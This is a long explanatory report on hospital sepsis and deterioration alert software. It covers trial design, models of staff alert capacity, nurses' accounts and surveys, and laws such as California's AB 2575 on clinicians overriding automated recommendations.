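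The main obstacle to these trials is the number of patients they need. If 10% of flagged patients die when alerts go directly to the treating team, and an intermediary would lower that to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for similarities among patients on the same ward. Detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 in each group. The two Barnes-Jewish trials together had fewer than 3,000. Kaiser's programme produces about 16,000 alerts a year, so a trial there could reach the larger size in a few years.

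A smaller trial could measure how long a physician takes to see the patient after an alert, and how many patients get worse in the meantime. It would show whether the extra step speeds up or delays care, but could not show whether an intermediary saves lives. Hospitals might also find either trial easier to accept than one with hidden alerts, since someone would receive every alert. Stanford's committee ended its trial early to extend the alerts to all patients, a reason that would not apply to either of these trials.

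## Models of how many alerts staff can handle

A trial big enough to compare two ways of handling alerts could take years, so some researchers use mathematical models to work out how many alerts staff can deal with and which patients they should be alerted about. The simplest calculation uses only a hospital's own alert counts.

### Alert volumes at Duke and Kaiser

Sendak and colleagues report that before launching Sepsis Watch, Duke's clinicians agreed that one rapid response nurse should get at most four high-risk alerts an hour, which would allow 96 a day. The actual volume was about 21 patients a day (14 who met the definition of sepsis and 7 at high risk), or less than one an hour.

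But a daily average doesn't show how busy individual hours can get. If those 21 patients appeared at random times, the nurse would get five or more in the same hour only about once every three weeks. In an hour with three times the average rate, the chance of getting five or more would be about one in eight. Duke's weekly reports showed how new patients were spread over the day, which is more useful for staffing than a daily total.

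The ceiling also counts only new alerts, but the nurse follows patients in treatment for up to six hours. The number of patients on the nurse's list equals the number added per hour multiplied by the hours each one stays. If physicians treated all 14 daily sepsis patients, the nurse would be following three or four at a time. At four high-risk alerts an hour, with one in five leading to treatment, the nurse would be following about five of those patients while starting a new case every 15 minutes. Duke's nurses also had patients elsewhere in the hospital, so four alerts an hour looks like the limit for one bad hour rather than a sustainable workload.

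Kaiser Permanente reports about 16,000 alerts a year, which is about 44 a day, or 2 at each of its 21 hospitals. If each alert took a remote monitoring nurse 20 minutes, a figure chosen here for illustration, a nurse screening alerts for one hospital would have about 40 minutes of this work in 24 hours. A nurse covering all 21 would have nearly 15 hours of it, and about six in ten alerts would arrive while the nurse was still busy with an earlier one. Kaiser would therefore need at least two remote nurses on duty to avoid frequent delays, but far fewer than 21.

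Pooling seems to have reduced the number of staff needed elsewhere too. AHRQ reports that the remote sepsis team at WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania, needed fewer than half the staff of on-site teams. WellSpan also switched off alerts for the period just after surgery, when vital signs that are normal for recovery often look like sepsis. Houston Methodist, in Texas, added a cheaper first round of review. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* (2026) describes technicians who review alerts from wearable sensors and dismiss about half before a remote intensive care nurse sees the rest.

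### A model of limited time and imperfect compliance

Counting alerts shows whether staff can keep up, but not where to set the alert threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, April 2026) presents a model for setting it. One use of the model is a sepsis programme in which a physician assistant (a clinician who can diagnose and prescribe under a physician's supervision) checks on patients during a shift.

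The model assumes *N* patients and at most *M* checks. A patient without an alert gets onto the physician assistant's list with probability *p*, for example because a ward nurse asks. An alert raises this probability by *d*, but the physician assistant may still not follow it up. If the software flags a share *f* of the patients, the expected number of requests for a check is *N* × (*p* + *d* × *f*).

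If there are more requests than *M*, the model assumes that chance decides which patients get checked. The aim is to check as many patients as possible who really need treatment. That number is the number of checks multiplied by the average risk of the patients who make up the requests:

(*p* × average risk of all patients + *d* × *f* × average risk of flagged patients) ÷ (*p* + *d* × *f*)

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The software ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of a request without an alert and a 60% chance with one, and there is room for 20 checks. The last column below follows from their figures.

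| Share flagged | Requests without an alert | Requests after an alert | Average risk per request | Patients in need who get a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 0.65 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 8 | 12 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 7 | 18 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 6 | 24 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves five of the 20 checks unused, while flagging 20% fills them all. Flagging 30% does slightly better still, even though five requests go unmet, because high-risk patients make up more of the pool from which patients are randomly picked. Above 30%, the additional flagged patients have lower risks and begin to take checks from patients who need them more, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalization.

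The best policy is to flag the larger of two shares of patients. The first is the share that just fills the available checks, (*M*/*N* − *p*) ÷ *d*. The second is the share that gives the highest average risk per request, which is 29% in this example and does not depend on *M*. With room for 40 checks, the hospital should flag 60% of patients to fill them. With room for only 10, requests made without alerts already use every check, so a manager who only wanted to match capacity would turn the software off. About 5 of the 10 patients checked would then be in need, compared with about 7 if the software flagged 29%.

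The refinement therefore matters most when staff are very short of time. With 20 checks available it was worth only 0.2 of a patient.

### The simulation at NewYork-Presbyterian

Chan and colleagues tested the model on records of 85,160 hospital stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals were using simple vital-sign and blood-count rules to trigger sepsis alerts, and were considering Epic's sepsis score instead. In the simulation, a physician assistant covered 200 patients in an eight-hour shift and could do between 10 and 100 checks. The assistant had to divide those checks between new alerts and patients already in treatment. Each patient with sepsis who began treatment within the shift counted as a success.

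In the model, a hospital that fixed its threshold to flag the top 20% or 40% of patients, without considering staff time, found up to 40% fewer sepsis patients than it could have. To make up a loss that large with the same threshold, it would need about 67% more staff time. Flagging 20% of 200 patients leads to 40 requests, and flagging 40% leads to 60. Each fixed threshold therefore suits only one staffing level, so a ward with different staffing at night would need a different threshold then.

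The results are also relevant to choosing which software to buy. Epic's score had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained had 0.806. When the physician assistant had time for 10 to 30 checks, the researchers' model found 13.1% more sepsis patients on average, and up to 22.8% more. A third model had the highest AUC, 0.854, but found no more patients than the researchers' model. AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that a hospital would never use, and the researchers' model did better than Epic's among the highest-risk patients. Chan and colleagues propose a measure called Operational AUC, which counts only the thresholds a hospital would choose given its staffing.

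Thirty checks in eight hours leaves 16 minutes for each, and 100 leaves less than five, so the range in which the choice of model mattered is probably the realistic one. But the gains are small in absolute terms. About 0.7% of the observations preceded sepsis within eight hours, which would be 1.4 patients out of 200. Even if the software flagged everyone and there was time for every request, the physician assistant would reach only 60% of them, so a 22.8% improvement would mean at most one extra patient every five shifts.

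In *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (2026), van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues compared four simpler scores in Australia, using data from 683,617 admissions to 11 hospitals. Here too, the score with the highest AUC, NEWS2, did not create the least work. Queensland's own score had a higher positive predictive value at every alert level and produced fewer alerts. Alerts ranged from 1 to 18 per 100 patient days, depending on the score and the alert level, which is 5 to 90 alerts a day in a hospital with 500 patients.

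### How well the assumptions fit a hospital

The simulation's most important numbers, a 10% chance of a check without an alert and a 60% chance with one, are estimates the researchers made with help from a clinician at NewYork-Presbyterian. Alerts had much less effect in the second trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, where they raised the share of patients the nurse phoned a physician about from 19.6% to 28.7%. With these rates in the 100-person example, the best threshold raises the average risk per check from 0.50 to only 0.55, compared with 0.71 under the original assumptions. A hospital whose staff respond to alerts as they did at Barnes-Jewish would gain little from adjusting its threshold until it had improved that response.

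Chan and colleagues show that a hospital could estimate the two probabilities from past records, and that even 100 records would give a threshold within about 1% of the best result. They tested this on simulated data in which flagged patients got more checks only because of the alerts. In a real hospital, flagged patients are sicker and would get more attention anyway, so a simple comparison of flagged and unflagged patients would exaggerate the alerts' effect.

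The basic model also assumes that ward staff choose patients to ask about no better than chance. This seems unlikely for nurses, whose worry alone was often a good reason for a call in the São Paulo study. The assumption matters because, when time is short, the model recommends sending extra alerts partly to crowd out these requests. In the 100-person example, if the patients staff asked about had an average risk of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best share to flag when time is short would fall from 29% to 15%. In an extension by Chan and colleagues, too, a hospital whose staff already ask about the right patients can send fewer alerts.

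Chance also matters less when someone sorts the list. The researchers ran the simulation again with a physician assistant who gave half or all of the checks to the patients with the highest scores. Their rule still worked well unless there was time for very few checks, when it was better to flag more patients and have the assistant sort them. A rapid response nurse who reads charts can sort patients using more than the score, so a hospital with such a nurse can tolerate more false alerts. But the model doesn't account for the time it takes to read charts.

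Another version of the model had two strengths of alert, a passive flag in the record that raised the chance of a check by 10 percentage points and a direct page that raised it by 50. When the hospital could page only about 20 patients, it found up to about 60% fewer sepsis patients by putting a passive flag on everyone else than by choosing carefully who got either alert. A hospital that uses coloured icons as well as pages because the icons seem to add no work may therefore be using up staff time on low-risk patients.

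### From alert to treatment

The NewYork-Presbyterian simulation assumes that a patient with sepsis gets timely treatment once the physician assistant checks on them. At hospitals like Duke, a nurse has to persuade a physician first, and patients can be missed at each step. In an invented example, the software flags 60 of 100 deteriorating patients, the nurse alerts a physician to 50 of those, and the physician acts in time on 40.

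| Change | Flagged | Passed on | Treated in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Software flags 70% instead of 60% | 70 | 58 | 47 |
| Physician acts on 95% instead of 80% | 60 | 50 | 48 |
| Both improvements | 70 | 58 | 55 |
| Software flags 70%, but the nurse has no time to pass on more | 70 | 50 | 40 |

Better software and a better response from physicians help about equally here, so a hospital should compare their costs. Better detection could help more in the long run, because perfect software would bring the total to 67, while a perfect response from physicians would bring it only to 50. However, hospitals often increase detection by lowering the alert threshold. For eCARTv5, lowering it from 97 to 93 catches about a third more of the readings that precede deterioration but roughly doubles the number of alerts. If the nurse was already handling as many alerts as possible,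 the last row of the table shows the result.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* considers a 24-bed ward for frail older patients that adds a looser rule, under which one very abnormal vital sign is enough to trigger an alert. Every ten days, the ward would catch one more deterioration and have about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. A ward might accept this if a nurse can spare the time for 14 short visits in ten days, but a response team covering 20 such wards would have 28 more visits a day.

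Whether the software is worth having can depend on how well the resulting care works. *Beyond predictive metrics* simulates a clinician who sees up to eight patients every Monday to keep them from returning to hospital. Using either of two standard risk scores to choose the patients cost more than it saved if the clinician prevented fewer than about 6% or 7% of readmissions.

The table leaves out patients whom staff find without an alert. Some of the 60 patients in the first row who miss treatment would get it because a nurse noticed them. Some of the 40 who are treated would have been treated without the alert, like the many patients in Stanford's sepsis trial who were already on antibiotics when the alert came. A hospital that credits the software with all 40 will overestimate its benefit.

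### Aiming the software at high-risk patients

Hospitals can save staff time by using complex software only for patients who are already at high risk. Yesil (2026) recommends this in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, based on a study of 15 Danish hospitals in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The study compared how well NEWS and a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history predicted which patients would die within 24 hours. It covered about two million admissions between 2018 and 2023. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Complex models, marginal benefits*.

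The machine-learning model had the higher AUC, 0.932 against 0.902. But the researchers mainly compared the scores by net benefit, which is the number of correct alerts minus a penalty for false ones. The penalty depends on how many patients staff are willing to check to find one who is dying. If they would check 20, each false alert cancels one-nineteenth of a correct one. By this measure, the machine-learning model's advantage was equivalent to at most 1.8 more correct identifications per 10,000 patients in the 2025 version, and 1.9 in the published one.

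According to Yesil, the gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with 7 or more. The second figure is large partly because many more patients in that group die. If the group made up 1% of admissions, its gain would amount to less than one patient per 10,000 across the hospital. Targeting patients with high scores would find most of the patients that running the model everywhere would find, and staff would deal with far fewer alerts.

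The researchers also tested a shorter version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. They estimated that it would save about three minutes per patient encounter, equivalent to 98 full-time posts across the hospitals. The shorter score made almost as many identifications as the full score among low-risk patients, but 60.2 fewer per 10,000 among high-risk ones. The study sorted patients into these groups by the full score, so a hospital that wanted to use the shorter score only for low-risk patients would still have to measure blood pressure and temperature to know who they were.

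This evidence comes from using old records to predict death within a day, so no nurse responded to any of the alerts. Patients with a NEWS of 7 or more already have abnormal vital signs, and staff are probably watching them. If sepsis alerts are meant to catch patients before they look ill, running the software only on this group would defeat their purpose. A randomised trial could compare wards that run the complex model on everyone with wards that run it only on patients above a certain NEWS.

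Other researchers have developed more general tools for such decisions. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to calculate net benefit when a hospital can't act on every alert. Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues (2023) built APLUS, which simulates a model inside a hospital's own workflow.

### Alarm fatigue and delay

The model by Chan and colleagues assumes that an alert raises the chance of a check by the same amount whether the software flags 5 patients or 100. If there is enough staff time, the formula therefore recommends flagging everyone. Duke's experience with its pop-up shows why this assumption is unrealistic. Suppose a hospital with room for 40 checks follows the formula and flags 60 of 100 patients, but the extra alerts lower the response rate from 60% to 40%. The hospital would get 28 requests for checks instead of 40. A manager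 who saw idle staff and used the same formula would flag even more patients and make the alarm fatigue worse.

The model also gives a check in the first ten minutes of a shift the same value as one in the eighth hour, although a sepsis patient may have passed the three-hour limit for treatment by then. Nurses at Duke often waited for more results before they called, and a count of completed checks doesn't include such delays. Chan and colleagues suggest adding queues and changes in staffing to future versions. Capan, Ivy and colleagues account for time in their model of when to call the rapid response team by having the patient's condition change from one decision to the next.

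In these calculations, a false alert only takes up staff time. In practice it can also lead to unnecessary treatment, as may have happened in the SCREEN trial. If each false alert carried even a small risk of harm, the best threshold would be higher than the one the formula gives, and the difference would be largest in a well-staffed hospital where someone acts on every alert.

Some of these gaps are hard to fill from hospital records, which don't show why a nurse stopped trusting an alert. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, a study protocol from April 2026, proposes that researchers and employees of one health system together draw a model of why staff adopt or abandon early-warning scores. The model could include how false alerts reduce trust.

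## Nurses' reports, surveys and incidents

Hospital records rarely show why a nurse distrusted an alert or what happened when the nurse refused to act on one. Nurses' accounts provide some of this information, although many of the published ones come from people campaigning for tighter rules on AI. The most widely cited account is Adam Hart's, from an emergency department in Nevada.

### The alert that Hart refused to follow

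Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, told his story in *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, February 2026). A few years earlier, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the electronic record. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

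When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing. Fluids raise blood pressure, but if the kidneys can't remove the extra water, it may build up in the lungs. He explained this to the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

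In an earlier Associated Press article, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Perrone (2025) gives a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. The article does not mention dopamine. Both versions depend on Hart's memory of an event years earlier, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) does not date the event or name the software, which could have been a machine-learning model or a simple set of rules.

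The alert may have been correct, since a woman with very low blood pressure could well have had sepsis. Hart disputed the treatment, so a more accurate model would not have helped him, but a protocol requiring staff to check for kidney failure before giving fluids might have. It is also uncertain whether the fluids would have harmed her. Physicians in Stanford's sepsis trial often gave less than the recommended volume because they feared overloading patients with fluid, so this was a decision for a physician.

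| Step | What happened, by Hart's account | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The hospital tied a sepsis flag to immediate fluids | A required check for kidney failure |
| Alert | The flag appeared before Hart had examined the patient | A warning about dialysis, if the record mentioned it |
| Order | The charge nurse told Hart to start fluids | Waiting for the examination |
| Objection | Hart reported the catheter, and the charge nurse repeated the order | A rule to call a physician when a nurse objects |
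| Refusal | Hart would not give the fluids | A physician overheard and changed the treatment |

The physician happened to be within earshot. If Hart and the charge nurse had argued in a closed room, the patient's treatment would have depended on which of them backed down.

Other hospitals involve a physician or another prescriber from the start. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) tells ward nurses who receive an alert to notify the provider, ask for direction and record the call. This is slower if the provider doesn't answer, which is one reason hospitals adopt nurse-led protocols. The American Hospital Association's case study *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI* reports that compliance with Medicare's sepsis measure rose from 54% to 90% after the hospital introduced such a protocol and Mednition's triage software. A compliance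 rate measures how often staff completed the required steps, but not whether each step suited the patient.

### Automation bias or obedience

The charge nurse's behaviour looks like automation bias, since the nurse apparently gave the alert more weight than a catheter that anyone could see. But the nurse may have doubted the alert and been afraid to depart from the protocol. Training in the software's weaknesses could help with automation bias, but it would do little for a nurse who already distrusts the alert and expects trouble for ignoring it.

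*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, conducted between January and March 2025. The survey covered alert fatigue, moral distress and psychological safety, which is the sense that one can speak up in a team without being punished. It measured what nurses intended to do, and saying on a survey that one would override an alert is much easier than refusing a charge nurse while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

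A simulation could test whether nurses give the fluids because of automation bias or because a charge nurse pressures them. Nurses would treat a mannequin with a dialysis catheter and a sepsis alert. For a randomly chosen half of the nurses, an actor playing the charge nurse would insist on fluids. If many nurses gave the fluids without any pressure, automation bias would be the more likely cause. If they did so mainly when the charge nurse insisted, the hospital would need to change how staff handle objections.

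### The AI Now Institute and the nurses' associations

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report the AI Now Institute published in November, begins with a night shift worked by a fictional nurse, Susan. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in 12 hours. While she is checking one patient, a remote nurse whose name and location she never learns sends her to a different patient, who is at risk of falling. The remote nurse can see the risk but may not know what Susan would have to leave unfinished. Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her shift can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

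Wells and Park listed tools from news reports, industry sources and focus groups with nurses, then examined three in depth: a scheduling system, a patient-monitoring device and Epic's charting software. They left out older scores with fixed points, such as the Modified Early Warning Score. The report is therefore better evidence about how many systems a nurse has to manage than about whether deterioration alerts help patients.

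They also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible when a tool is wrong. Their footnote cites a 2024 union survey and the *Scientific American* article about Hart. A column by Mayo Clinic Platform says that some healthcare providers are starting to press staff to follow AI alerts, and it also uses Hart as its example. A reader who sees the claim in all three places could easily mistake one nurse's story for several independent reports.

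The AI Now Institute describes its healthcare research as "action-oriented" in *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio*, and Wells has urged health workers at a union convention to scrutinise how their employers use AI. Neither fact makes the focus groups unreliable, but hospitals' written policies would be better evidence of whether nurses get guidance on responsibility.

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association, is more hopeful about sepsis alerts. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, an interview with Hagland (2026), he described a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours. A model could combine that rise with a slight fever and an old wound infection the patient forgot to mention. Goettl gave no figures on how often such software helps.

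Goettl's main worry was that developers build tools without involving nurses, and hospitals then give nurses these tools, which add work without solving a problem. He wants hospitals that are redesigning emergency triage to consult a triage nurse as well as a nurse who specialises in software, because only the triage nurse knows what it is like to get an alert halfway through assessing a patient. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Google and the Johnson & Johnson Foundation recently gave his organisation grants totalling $5 million to teach nurses AI skills. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, is much more hostile to the technology, but it also wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use it.

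### What the surveys asked

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in 2024. According to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*, 60% disagreed with a statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Advisory Board (2024) reported that 69% of the nurses asked said their own assessments had differed from the computer's. It also reported that where software predicted patients' outcomes or complications, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement.

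A disagreement between a nurse and the computer doesn't show which was right. Being unable to edit a score doesn't force nurses to follow it, since they can't edit blood test results either. The restriction matters when the score automatically triggers a treatment or determines how many nurses a ward gets.

Most of the other recent surveys come from businesses. The staffing firm AMN Healthcare published *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025), and the hiring marketplace Incredible Health published the *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026). Nurse.org, a website for nurses, published *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026). The publisher Elsevier sponsored the survey in Becker's ASC's *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey produced *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* (2026), and Wolters Kluwer, which sells software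 to clinicians, produced *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AMN Healthcare, 2025 | US nurses familiar with AI in healthcare | 45% named patient safety among their top three concerns about AI, and 25% named false notifications |
| Incredible Health, 2026 | 2,240 US nurses | 8% said frontline staff were always included in decisions about AI, and one in five said AI tools "just appear" |
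| Nurse.org, 2026 | Nurses | 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care, and 39% were unsure |
| Elsevier, 2026 | 2,575 physicians and nurses in 118 countries | 41% of nurses said decisions about AI rarely or never reflected their views |
| McKinsey, 2026 | More than 500 US nurses | Over 80% thought AI could help improve patient care |
| Wolters Kluwer, 2026 | Clinicians and patients | 70% of nurses were concerned that relying on AI would erode skills |

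The Nurse.org and McKinsey results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A nurse can believe that AI could improve care and still not trust the tools on the ward today. The finding that nurses feel left out is better supported, because surveys with different sponsors and questions agree on it. Physicians are less aware of the problem; in the Elsevier survey, only 19% thought that decisions left out nurses' views.

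These results provide little information about early-warning alerts. The nurses in the Incredible Health survey used AI mostly for charting, patient education materials and drug lookups. *Nurses' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Practice* (Lansdowne, Sperling and colleagues, 2026) reports that most nurses at a large university-affiliated health system in the south-eastern United States had limited experience with either generative or predictive AI. Some nurses may also receive AI alerts without knowing it. Duke never called Sepsis Watch artificial intelligence, so a nurse who used it every shift could honestly have answered in a survey that they had never worked with AI.

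The Wolters Kluwer result measures worry about losing skills, not actual skill loss. Researchers could test whether alerts weaken nurses' judgement by giving simulated patients to nurses who have worked with alerts for a year and to similar nurses who have not. They could then compare how quickly each group notices a deterioration when no alert appears.

One academic survey covers a role closer to the intermediary's. Muir and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked 880 hospital nurses about virtual nurses, who work with patients remotely. HealthDay's *Virtual nursing programs may not offload in-hospital nurses* (2025) reports that 57% said the virtual nurses had not reduced their workload, and 10% of that group, or about 6% of all respondents, said it had increased. Interruptions like Susan's may therefore be real but add little to most nurses' total work. But the virtual nurses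 mainly observed patients, handled admissions and discharges, and taught patients, so nurses might feel differently about someone who passes on alerts.

### Tracking patients and tracking nurses

Software that watches patients can also record what nurses do. In September, Diaz (2026) reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* that 65% of nursing professionals surveyed said their behaviour was being tracked. Tracking could mean anything from a badge that shows a nurse's location to software that times each task, so the figure doesn't show how many nurses have lost pay or faced discipline because of it. Jamie Brown, president of the Michigan Nurses Association, told a federal hearing that employers use such data to make "unreasonable and inaccurate decisions", according to *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

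A hospital needs to record when nurses answer alerts so that it can find out why a patient waited four hours, but the same record shows which nurse was late. Under a documentation check like Kaiser's, a nurse who fears discipline has good reason to enter the required phrase on time, even if the examination was rushed.

### Testing the claims on each side

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's Modesto hospital, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from the central monitoring team were false. Mitchell said hospital policy requires staff to assess every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

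If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are much more accurate than Duke's red cards. An average Kaiser hospital has about two alerts a day, of which about one would be false. Responding to a false alert each day is a modest amount of work, though it can come at a very bad time. In the comparison of Kaiser's hospitals, deaths did not rise among patients without alerts, which gives little support to Mitchell's fear that other patients suffer. However, those data end in early 2019, and average results could hide harm at one understaffed hospital.

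Nurses' complaints about another device proved well founded. In 2023, UC Davis Health tried the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said the device reported changes in vital signs without specifics and often sent nurses to patients who were fine. Managers suggested it could help detect bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that its early signs are slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient, neither of which the sensor measures.

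The hospital stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe said that nurses were noticing the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device, while the hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. By either account, the nurses had identified a real weakness before the hospital decided to stop. The hospital also tested the device alongside ordinary monitoring and dropped it when it showed no clear benefit, as critics ask hospitals to do.

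Hospitals respond to such criticism by saying that clinicians remain in charge. St. Rose told *Scientific American* that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, and Kaiser said that decisions stay with its care teams. In Hart's account, clinicians did make every decision, but stopping the treatment required one of them to disobey an order. The hospitals' statements describe a policy, and a hospital could show that the policy works by publishing how often staff decline an alert's recommendation, their reasons and what happens to those patients.

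A duty to look at the patient is also different from a duty to treat. Kaiser's policy, as Mitchell describes it, takes time but leaves the treatment decision open, whereas the order Hart received left no choice. A hospital can reasonably require somebody to respond to every alert and still let the person who examines the patient reject the treatment.

Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, advises hospitals to ask nurses first and to believe the nurse when nurse and doctor disagree. He was talking about designing AI tools, where nurses know best how the work is done. His advice would be too strong as a rule for diagnosis, particularly when the nurse is remote and has seen only the chart.

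### Who answers for a mistake

In the United States, state law sets each profession's scope of practice, the tasks its members may perform. A registered nurse can assess a patient, question an order and refuse to carry it out if it seems unsafe, but generally can't prescribe a different drug. Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he needed a physician to order dopamine. A hospital that gives nurses the right to override an alert also needs a prescriber who will come when they do so.

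If a patient sues, the court will usually ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have in the same situation. An alert is part of that situation but doesn't settle the question. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled with water, he would have had trouble blaming the software, because he had seen the catheter. The hospital might have been liable for its protocol and for its employees' actions. If Hart had refused and the woman had died because treatment came too late, he would have had to justify the refusal.

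Physicians face a similar problem, which is why some at Duke asked whether the sepsis calls were related to lawsuits. A documented call proves that someone warned them. Expert Institute, which supplies expert witnesses to lawyers, published an opinion on a patient with sepsis whom an emergency department had sent home. The expert thought the physician had probably been negligent, because both the electronic record and the nurse had pointed to sepsis. This is one expert's view, not a court's ruling, but it shows how a lawyer could use an alert. A short note giving the reason and the time of the next check better protects a physician who declines treatment.

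A nurse who follows Northern Light's instruction has a record of notifying the provider, which makes it hard to accuse the nurse of ignoring the alert. To cover a case like Hart's, a hospital's policy would also have to specify whom to call if the provider doesn't respond or a senior nurse insists on a treatment that looks dangerous.

### Laws on overriding software

National Nurses United has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations and wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Its affiliate, the California Nurses Association, and California's union federation sponsored a state bill on the subject, AB 2575. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the April 2026 version would require employers to tell staff that they may override software if they judge this appropriate for the patient and are acting within their scope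 of practice, or if the standard of care or the law requires it.

AB 2575 would also bar a software company sued over a bad recommendation from arguing that the nurse should have overridden it and that the nurse's failure to do so was the real cause of the injury. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, says health workers are in a "double bind" because they take the blame if they follow a wrong recommendation and risk retaliation if they don't.

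Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* reports opponents' claim that the bill would shield clinicians whose overrides harm patients. Ortega replied that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care. The April version supports her, since it makes the right to override depend on scope of practice and contains nothing that excuses careless decisions. It would still be hard to tell whether an employer had disciplined a nurse for overriding the software or for doing so carelessly.

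National Nurses United announced that California's legislature passed AB 2575 in 2026. An ordinary bill passed that year can't take effect before 1 January 2027, so AB 2575 does not yet protect anyone. Senator Ed Markey introduced the federal Right to Override Act in October 2025, and LegisTrack's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists it as in committee. Markey told a Senate hearing that some nurses can't override software without a superior's permission. His bill would prohibit retaliation and give workers seats on a committee overseeing the software. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*, it would also restrict the sharing of override data that identify individual clinicians. That restriction would make it harder for managers to use a list of overrides against the nurses on it.

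The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) would keep AI decision support under a registered nurse's control, but would make breaches of the bill's AI rules grounds for disciplining the nurse. The bill went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026.

Some older protections already apply. Texas prohibits retaliation against nurses who refuse to violate the state's nursing rules, if they give that reason when they refuse. The law doesn't mention software, but it could cover an order prompted by an alert. Union contracts can be more specific. Becker's Hospital Review reports that nurses at 17 hospitals run by the HCA chain have won terms on AI, and Beebe used a clause in UC Davis's contract to demand a meeting before the BioButton arrived.

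The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output, and it names automation bias as a danger. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a 1,050-bed Romanian hospital whose deterioration software will probably count as high-risk under the Act. Researchers surveyed the nurses there about 18 months after the system's launch in September 2024, before the Act's duties for hospitals using such software applied. The hospital had already classed the software as high-risk and written its own procedure for using it.
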